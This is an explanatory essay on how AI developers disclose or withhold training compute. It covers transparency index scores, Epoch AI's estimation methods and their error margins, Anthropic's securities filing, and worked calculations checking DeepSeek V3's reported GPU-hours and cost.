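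OpenAI did not explain how a compute figure would help its competitors, but its reasoning was probably that rivals could combine the figure with what they can already observe, such as the model's speed, price and test scores.

Suppose a company announces that its new model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rival could start by estimating the number of active parameters from how fast the model writes. To write a token for a single user, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 26.8 trillion bytes per second. If the model has 200 billion active parameters and each takes up two bytes, the maximum speed is

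26.8 × 10¹² ÷ (200 × 10⁹ × 2) = 67 tokens per second

A rival that measured a speed just below this might guess that the model has 200 billion parameters. The guess would be rough, because the rival doesn't know how many chips the company uses or how it stores the parameters, and some techniques produce several tokens each time the chips read them. Price is an even weaker clue, since it includes an unknown profit margin.

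The rival can then turn the 6ND rule around to estimate the amount of training data:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 200 × 10⁹) = 25 × 10¹², or 25 trillion tokens

For GPT-3, the same calculation gives 300 billion tokens, which matches OpenAI's table. If the new model had anywhere from 150 to 300 billion parameters, the result would be between 17 and 33 trillion tokens. A rival could still use that range to judge whether it has been training on far too little text.

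Cost is simpler to estimate. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 21 million H100-hours, which would cost about $42 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. A rival could use this estimate to judge how much further the company could afford to scale up.

The most valuable thing a rival can infer from a published compute figure is algorithmic progress. If a company reported using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a rival that had needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same test scores would learn that someone had found a way to train three times as efficiently. The rival wouldn't know the method, but knowing that one exists would make searching for it a much better investment.

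DeepMind's models show how valuable this kind of information can be. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Chinchilla has 70 billion and took 5.63 × 10²³, but it was the better model. A reader could calculate from the sizes and compute alone that DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text. DeepMind published this finding, and other developers could then train better models for the same money. If it had kept the finding secret, it might have held that advantage for some time.

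A company that is the only one to publish its compute also gets nothing in return. Every developer might be better off if all published, since each would learn from the rest, but each does better still by withholding its own figure and reading everyone else's. Voluntary norms tend to be weak in this situation, even when nobody objects to them.

### How much secrecy protects

One reply is that competitors can already estimate much of what companies withhold. Outsiders such as Epoch AI publish estimates for undisclosed models, and a large AI company can probably do better, because it knows what similar runs cost and hires people from its rivals. If so, secrecy mostly affects academics, journalists and governments, who have fewer ways to find out. But if estimates were so good that rivals would learn nothing new from a published figure, others wouldn't learn much from it either.

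A company could also round the figure. If it rounded to one significant figure, 3 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 2.5 to 3.5 × 10²⁵, which adds little to a rival's existing uncertainty about the model's size. Rounding to the nearest power of ten would hide far more and still let others follow the long-run growth of training compute. Neither fully answers the competitive argument, since rivals could still see a threefold gain in efficiency after rounding to one significant figure.

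Delaying publication deals with that problem better. More than three years after GPT-4's release, its training compute would be of very little use to a company planning a new model, but it would still help researchers study how much performance has come from scale. Competition is therefore a fairly good reason to withhold an exact figure at launch, but a poor reason to withhold it forever.

Changes in how developers train models have also reduced what a rival could learn from a compute total. Rivals can use the 6ND rule to infer the number of training tokens from a total only if nearly all the compute went into pretraining. Where reinforcement learning takes a large and unknown share, they can't separate out the pretraining compute that the rule needs. Publishing a single total is therefore less risky than it was in 2023. A figure for each stage would be more useful to researchers, but it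 would make the calculation possible again.

Some developers do publish their training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when the model was among the strongest available. This is the best counterexample to the idea that a leading developer can't publish its compute and stay competitive, but Meta's position was unusual. It let anyone download the model, so rivals could already count the parameters, and it didn't depend on selling access. A company that earns most of its money from a closed model has more to lose by publishing.

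### Whether publication feeds a race

OpenAI does not elaborate on either the safety reason or the competitive one. One plausible safety argument is that other companies and governments would learn from a published figure how much compute they need to catch up. They would then raise their budgets, and in the rush developers would spend less time testing models before release. A figure might also help a careless or malicious group decide that it could build a similar model.

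The argument that publishing compute would encourage a race has some force, because a precise target makes it easier to ask investors or a government for money. But GPT-4 itself was surely a much stronger encouragement than its compute total would have been. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. It also showed that developers could predict a large model's loss from runs 10,000 times smaller, which makes an expensive run look like a safer investment. If the aim was to avoid encouraging a race, OpenAI had more reason to withhold that result than the compute total.

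Secrecy could even make a race worse, because a company that doesn't know how much compute its rivals use may assume they use a lot and spend more to be safe. I know of no evidence that settles which effect is larger.

Withholding compute figures also hinders safety research. OpenAI argues that predicting a model's capabilities before training is important for safety, and hopes this will become a common goal in the field. Researchers outside the company can't test or extend its predictions without knowing the compute behind them. Giving the figures privately to safety researchers or a regulator would solve most of this problem without informing rivals, much as OpenAI proposed to do with its outside advisers.

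The pattern of which companies withhold compute fits commercial motives better than safety concerns. In the 2025 scorecard, Midjourney, which makes an image generator, disclosed as little about compute as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Fear of an arms race is an unlikely reason for Midjourney to hide its training compute.

Companies may also have motives they don't mention. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) points out that compute is tied to environmental impact, so disclosing it could expose a developer to legal liability. The carbon estimate for the Evolved Transformer had already shown that an energy figure can lead to bad publicity.

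### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Index is the most systematic record of how disclosure has changed. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere score each developer's main model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven concerned compute in 2023 and 2024, and nine did in 2025. The compute indicators cover the amount of compute, hardware, training time, energy and emissions.

| Share of compute indicators met | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
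|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 57% | 71% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Google | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Average of all developers scored | 17% | 51% | 26% |

Most of the jump in 2024 happened outside the largest companies. In 2023 the researchers had searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and six of the 14 gave new information about their compute usage. Among the eight developers scored in both years, the average rose by only 23 percentage points, and nearly all of that came from AI21 Labs and the group behind BigCode, an open project for models that write code. OpenAI and Google did not improve. Asking developers for reports seems to have worked when they had no strong reason to refuse.

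Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers and separated the compute of the final training run from the compute of the whole project:

| Information disclosed in 2025 | Developers out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Who provided the compute | 9 |
| Carbon emissions of the final run | 3 |
| Compute for the final run | 2 |
| Compute including research and development | 2 |
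| Energy for the final run | 2 |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed their compute, and both met all nine indicators. The other eleven developers met an average of 12%. Most of them got either no points or a single point for naming their compute provider, which for a company like Google means saying that it used its own data centres.

The fall from 51% to 26% overstates the change, because the indicators and the set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports in 2024.

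Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs gave 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 and no figure in 2025. Meta had described Llama 3 in great detail, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the company did not release a technical report for Llama 4. Meta did publish an emissions figure for Llama 4 of 1,999 tonnes, about 18% of the figure for the Llama 3.1 family. That suggests Llama 4 took less energy to train, but it doesn't tell readers how much compute Meta used.

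Wan and colleagues suggest that heavy investment has led companies to see compute as a competitive advantage. They also note that this can't explain why IBM discloses everything and Mistral nothing, so much of the difference must depend on each company's choices. Customers may be part of the reason, because businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks and want to know how the developer made it, while ordinary chatbot users rarely ask.

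The two companies that disclosed compute spent relatively little on their models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure for the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute. The count of two developers out of 13 therefore overstates how much the public knows, since those two probably account for a tiny fraction of the compute that all 13 used.

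IBM's breakdown still helps readers interpret other companies' figures. Of the $10 million, $4 million went on processing data, and $2 million each went on searching for good hyperparameters, the final pretraining run, and later training with its experiments. A company that reported only the final pretraining run would have accounted for a fifth of the model's cost.

### Practice in 2026

The December 2025 edition covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, so it can't show what they disclosed about later ones. The evidence from 2026 is patchier. Commercial developers still rarely publish how many active parameters their models have, which is why McGinness and colleagues had to assume a number. Without a published count, outsiders can't apply the 6ND rule, even if they can guess the amount of training data.

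Developers of downloadable models differ in how much they disclose about compute. Reflection's November 2026 report gives enough detail to calculate Beam's pretraining compute. In 2025, DeepSeek met four of the nine compute indicators and Alibaba met one. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and training time, but Wan and colleagues did not give it the point for the amount of compute.

### Compute spending in Anthropic's securities filing

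Anthropic met none of the nine compute indicators in 2025. A year later it published a lot about its compute spending because it wanted to sell shares to the public. US companies that do this must file an S-1, a registration statement that describes their finances and risks.

Anthropic's filing lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The company's revenue for the same period was $16.286 billion, so this expense equaled about 55% of revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charts the filing's quarterly compute costs since the start of 2025.

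Anthropic also disclosed its plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026) gives a lower figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They may be counting different contracts or periods. Rivals can learn a good deal from either figure about the capacity Anthropic expects to have, which is arguably more sensitive than the compute used for a model it has already released.

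We can infer very little about any particular model from these figures. If Anthropic had spent the whole $8.945 billion on H100s at $2 per hour and 40% utilisation, it would have bought about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly 170 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But a company like Anthropic also uses its chips to serve customers and run experiments. A training run that took 1% of the total would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one that took 10% would use about 6 × 10²⁶. Newer chips that do more work per dollar would raise all these numbers.

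Anthropic had to describe its finances to sell shares, so the filing doesn't show that the company considers the information harmless. It does show that a legal requirement can produce figures that three years of voluntary scoring did not. Competitors that go public face the same requirement, which removes some of the disadvantage of disclosing alone. Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year, and its investors could then compare the two companies' compute spending, though still in dollars rather than FLOP.

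## Epoch AI's estimates for models whose developers publish no figure

People who want to know how much compute went into a particular model can't work it out from a company's total spending, so they often turn to Epoch AI's public database of machine-learning models, which goes back to 1950. In November 2026, the database listed 3,731 models and had a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Some of these figures come from developers, and Epoch's staff estimated the others.

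The estimates are good enough to show how fast training compute has grown over the decades. They are much less reliable for a single model, especially a recent one from a large company.

### How the database assigns a figure

If a developer states a model's training compute, Epoch enters that number. Otherwise Epoch counts operations from the architecture and data, or estimates compute from chips, time and utilisation. The second method nearly always requires guessing the utilisation, because only 63 records give it. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, is documented well enough to use both methods, which give 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a difference of 9%.

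Many companies publish too little for either method, so Epoch AI also uses their passing remarks. In a mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch estimated Mistral Large's training compute from its training cost and a cloud provider's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used comments from Anthropic suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch converted this to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and listed 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the geometric mean of the two ends.

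When it has no remarks to work from either, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each benchmark, it plots the scores of models with known compute against their compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Newer models perform better with the same compute, so for leading models from 2024 Epoch fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.

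The curve flattens near the top, so the method is imprecise for tests on which a model scores close to 100%. On a standard logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% takes an increase in the logarithm of compute about 18 times as large as going from 50% to 51%.

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. Four of the results were:

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
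|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses little more than test scores. But Epoch could only test it on models with known compute, and companies that keep their compute secret may also have better training methods. A model trained more efficiently scores higher for the same compute, so the method would overestimate how much compute it used.

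Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do much more computation when they answer a question. It listed these two and six other models as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP without giving specific estimates.

Each record also has a confidence grade, which Epoch defines as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within 31. The grade describes whichever is least certain among compute, parameters and the amount of training data. The top of a Speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom, so that grade is mainly a warning not to rely on the number.

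### GPT-4 worked through

Epoch's current estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Those reports put the cluster at about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips. Each A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives Epoch's estimate of the duration as 90 to 100 days. Taking 95 days and a utilisation of 33%, the total is

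25,000 × (95 × 86,400 seconds) × (312 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

I chose 33% because it reproduces Epoch's figure. It is near the bottom of the 30% to 50% that Epoch considers typical of large runs. To see how much each assumption matters, suppose that the reported number of chips could be wrong by 40% in either direction:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
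| Days | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 33% | 50% |
| Total FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |

The number of chips matters most and the duration hardly matters. With 25,000 chips, 90 days and 50% utilisation, the total is 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the "up to 3e25 FLOP" that *Please Report Your Compute* gave soon after GPT-4's release.

Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a much wider range than the evidence warrants. The Decoder reports a narrower range from Epoch, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

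Inflection's statement that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute offers a rough check on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. On that estimate, 40% would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, and Epoch assumes that the successor used at least as much. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is weak evidence, because Inflection may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

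### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch's database began as the data for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, roughly in line with improvements in chips. It then doubled about every six months as deep learning spread. From around 2016, they grouped unusually large company models separately and found that the compute used to train them doubled about every ten months.

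The third trend depends on how the models are grouped. Sevilla and colleagues called a model large-scale if it used far enough more compute than other models from within two years of it, and they chose the cut-off partly by intuition. If large-scale models aren't treated as a separate group, growth seems to have been very fast until about 2017 and slower afterwards. Good compute figures alone wouldn't settle which description is better.

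According to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.7 months. For the largest language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The highest estimate in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958.

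The growth rate also depends on the starting point. GPT-4 was far larger than most of its contemporaries, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, is about 45 times GPT-4's, which works out to only threefold growth a year.

Governments can use such data to work out how many models a compute threshold would cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates current trends to forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Epoch also uses the hardware records to estimate electricity demand, multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by a smaller factor for cooling and other overhead. For 25,000 A100s at 400 watts each, this gives about 20 megawatts.

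### Separating better methods from more compute

Models improve partly because developers use more compute and partly because of algorithmic progress. To separate the two, researchers at Epoch fit a relationship of roughly this form to many models:

performance = f(C × 2^(t/h))

Here C is training compute, t is the model's release date in months, and h is the time better methods take to halve the compute needed for a given result. Comparing models from the same period shows how performance rises with compute, while comparing equally capable models from different periods shows how much compute better methods have saved. Erdil and Besiroglu used this kind of analysis for image classifiers and estimated a halving time of about nine months.

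Suppose one model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another, released two years later, reached the same score with 10²³. The required compute fell tenfold in 24 months, so it halved about every 7 months. If the later figure is an estimate that could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The halving time can't be calculated without a compute figure for both models.

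Compute estimates based on benchmark scores don't help measure algorithmic progress, because they already assume how much performance a given amount of compute produces. Epoch tells users to exclude them from studies of how compute relates to benchmark scores. Many of the strongest closed models have no other estimates, so researchers have to rely mainly on models from developers who disclose more.

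### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute had generally risen about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was an exception and very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

A change in training methods explains this. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it. New techniques for reasoning models then made this later training much more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. For example, a developer could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The tenfold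 estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that OpenAI used a smaller model because the larger one would have required too much time and too many experiments while the company faced strong competition.

This argument is plausible, but it relies on inferences about OpenAI's spending and schedule rather than published totals. It also applies only to the final training run. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

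Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, and its estimate for GPT-6 Astra is far higher. However, that estimate is also Epoch's inference, so it doesn't independently confirm the prediction.

### How many developers disclose their compute

The available figures on disclosure measure different things, so they don't form a single series:

| Period | Measure | Share |
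|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Notable models with data for an indirect estimate of training's environmental impact | 17% (0% to 33% in individual years) |
| 2022 | Notable models with published energy use or emissions | 10%, the peak |
| Early 2025 | Notable models with neither kind of information | More than half |
| 2025 | Leading developers that disclosed the compute of their main model's final run | 2 of 13 |
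| December 2026 | Notable models with any figure, including estimates | About half |

The first three rows come from Luccioni and colleagues, who used Epoch's list of notable models. The fourth comes from Wan and colleagues, and the last from Our World in Data's summary of 1,102 models. Developers must have stated their compute for a smaller share of notable models than the last row suggests, because many of the figures are Epoch's own estimates.

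The 17% shows that stating compute was never the norm. Outsiders could still estimate the compute for many older models because the papers described the architecture and the data. Companies now often withhold those details too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, data sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Both of Epoch's main methods depend on this information.

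### What errors do to the trends

Random errors in individual estimates have little effect on a long trend, so estimates that are nearly useless for a single model can still help measure the trend. For 100 models spread evenly over ten years, with 90% of the estimates within a factor of three of the truth, these errors add a standard error of only about 2% to the annual growth rate. If every estimate were Speculative, they would add about 8%.

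Errors that change over time are more damaging. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 but three times too low by 2026, true growth of fivefold a year would appear to be only 4.2-fold. This could happen if companies became more secretive and Epoch's assumptions lagged behind the companies' budgets.

Missing models cause a similar problem. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* warned that counting only models with known compute would leave out important ones such as Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* left out 2024 because the data for that year looked incomplete.

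Selection also affects which models count as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, one way to qualify is to have cost more than $1 million or 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. A model can't qualify this way without a cost estimate. The most famous closed models will qualify through their users or test results, but a large, obscure one might not.

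Comparisons between countries are especially vulnerable to errors in these estimates, because disclosure differs by company. The *AI Index* finds that US models use more compute than Chinese ones, but says the recent comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" because the US figures are not directly reported. If the benchmark method made efficient American models look twice as large as they are, it would double the apparent gap.

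### Compute that the estimates miss

Epoch's training compute figures are supposed to include the training that follows pretraining. Outsiders have few ways to measure this part. They can estimate pretraining compute from the parameter count and the amount of text, but for reinforcement learning they would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long each one was.

Leaving out later training hardly mattered when it took 1% of the compute. But Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match a fixed amount of pretraining after eight months. Epoch didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year, but even a short period of it would make an estimate based only on pretraining badly wrong.

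Epoch AI's estimates for these models leave out development compute entirely. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. It made similar calculations for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

### When new information tests an estimate

Two of Epoch AI's methods give different estimates for GPT-4.5. Its mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. A separate analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the first estimate. GPT-4.5 may have performed unusually poorly for its compute, or some of the chips may not have been running the whole time.

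Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on benchmark scores, agreed better with other evidence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million to $90 million would pay for 1.4 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate falls well inside this range, but the range is wide enough that many other estimates would too.

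In December 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a limit in FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as saying that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less". The limit includes post-training. A reply notes that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

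Epoch's 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover Opus 4, but if most of that model's stronger successors took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate was probably too high. The statement also shows that the trend in the largest runs is a poor guide to a particular company's compute use. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier.

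### Whether outside estimates are enough

Companies largely don't need to publish their compute for others to track long-run growth, because Epoch can estimate it. Training compute has grown by orders of magnitude, which is clear even without OpenAI's exact total.

The argument is much weaker for questions about particular models. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but couldn't confidently rule out. A regulator with a threshold at that level would have been unsure about 40% of the candidates. Scientists trying to measure algorithmic progress have a similar problem, since the estimates for closed models are often based on assumptions about that progress.

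The estimates also depend on other companies' disclosures. The benchmark method needs recent models with known compute, and the hardware method needs typical utilisation rates published by other developers. If Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all stopped publishing these details, Epoch's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic would get worse too.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies could publish each model's training compute almost immediately, because they already know it. Other kinds of transparency, such as public reporting of security incidents, take time to set up. Companies that consider an exact total too revealing could publish an upper limit for each model, as Anthropic did for most of its 2026 releases as a group. A published limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have ruled out many of the 22 models that Epoch couldn't rule out itself.

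## DeepSeek's published training cost and how it was misread

In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training V3, one of its leading models, had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, and it put the cost at $5.576 million. The hours fit the other details in its paper, so they are probably about right. But many people took the dollar figure as the whole cost of building the model, even though DeepSeek had written that it excluded earlier research and trials.

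### What the V3 paper disclosed

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the hours down by stage:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. It computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

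DeepSeek measured the GPU-hours, then calculated the dollar figure from an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It mostly runs its own data centres, so it didn't pay that price. At $4 per GPU-hour, the reported cost of the same run would have been $11.2 million.

The table's figures add up and agree with the rest of the paper. DeepSeek reports using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 54 days on its 2,048 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the same number of chips, which also works out to about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion.

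### Counting only the active parameters

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each have 256 small networks called routed experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. In each of these layers, a router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to eight of them. The other 248 do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so their parameters don't count toward N in the 6ND rule.

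Each expert has about 44 million parameters (three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers). The routed experts therefore have

58 × 256 × 44.04 million ≈ 654 billion parameters

and the ones that work on a single token have

58 × 8 × 44.04 million ≈ 20 billion

The remaining 17 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts. Anyone can check these counts, because the model is free to download. Epoch AI did the first calculation from the model's configuration file.

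Pretraining compute was therefore about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much. The chips could not have done this much computation in the published hours, because they would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak speed.

Inactive experts still take up memory, and the GPUs have to send each token to whichever chips hold its experts. Epoch AI calculates that, without optimization, sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone could have taken 11 days of the run. DeepSeek reduced this delay by overlapping communication with computation and limiting how many machines each token could be sent to. Mixture-of-experts models can still need more GPU-hours than expected from their FLOP count.

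### Checking the hours against the operations

At the H100's 16-bit peak, which the H800 shares, the pretraining hours allow at most

(2.664 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

so the implied utilisation is 35%. The peak for 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high, which halves the utilisation to 17%. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications but kept attention and a few other parts at higher precision, so the fairest figure lies somewhere in between. Epoch AI got 23% by assuming a slower version of the H800.

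DeepSeek's engineers later published their own utilisation, measured against the 16-bit peak. They gave two figures. One counts only attention's comparisons with earlier tokens, and the other counts the full grid of comparisons between all tokens, which is about twice as many. Multiplying the operations per token by 14.8 trillion tokens gives three totals for the same run:

| What the count includes | Total FLOP | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
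|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 17% |
| Attention to earlier tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 19% |
| Full attention grid | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 44% | 22% |

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its GPU-hours and concluded that the figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total.

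These checks can reveal a large understatement of the hours used, but not a small one. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many hours as it reported, its utilisation would have been under 4%, which is hard to believe. Twice as many hours would have meant 17% against the 16-bit peak, which is low but possible. Outsiders also have to trust DeepSeek's token count.

### How a training run became the price of a model

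On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. On 27 January, NVIDIA's shares fell about 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. According to CTV News, investors worried that DeepSeek's cheaper systems threatened the dominance of leading AI companies, including NVIDIA. If $6 million was enough to build such a model, the industry might need far fewer chips.

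The training figure can't have been the only cause, since it had been public for a month. R1 also cost only $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. But the $6 million figure was easy to repeat, and people attributed it to R1 even though it was for V3.

On the day of the fall, Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Gavin Baker considered the $6 million figure misleading and had quoted DeepSeek's own list of what it excluded. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called the cost claims "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round.

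DeepSeek had said this itself, so the criticism applies more to the headlines than to the paper. But the paper's wording made the figure easy to misread. Its abstract says that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", and its introduction calls $5.576 million the "total training costs". The next sentence says that this figure excludes research, but neither the abstract nor the conclusion repeats this caveat.

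The fair comparison for V3's training cost is the cost of training another model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's GPU hours with the 30.84 million that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. At $2 per hour, Meta's run would have cost $62 million. V3 therefore cost about one-eleventh as much to train, and it also took about one-eleventh as many operations. That is a big improvement, but much smaller than the gap between $6 million and the billions that US companies were spending on data centres.

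### What the $5.576 million left out

The paper describes some of the excluded experiments. DeepSeek tested new methods, such as 8-bit training, on two smaller models with about 2.4 billion and 21 billion active parameters. The paper gives enough detail to estimate the compute for 13 of these runs, which used 0.3 to 1.33 trillion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, they took about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 19% of V3's pretraining compute. At the same utilisation as V3's pretraining, they would add about $1 million to the published cost.

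This estimate assumes that the 13 runs were all separate and that the models in the 8-bit tests had as many active parameters as those in the other tests. It covers only the experiments that DeepSeek chose to write up and excludes any other failed runs, early prototypes and tuning, so the true development compute was higher by an unknown amount.

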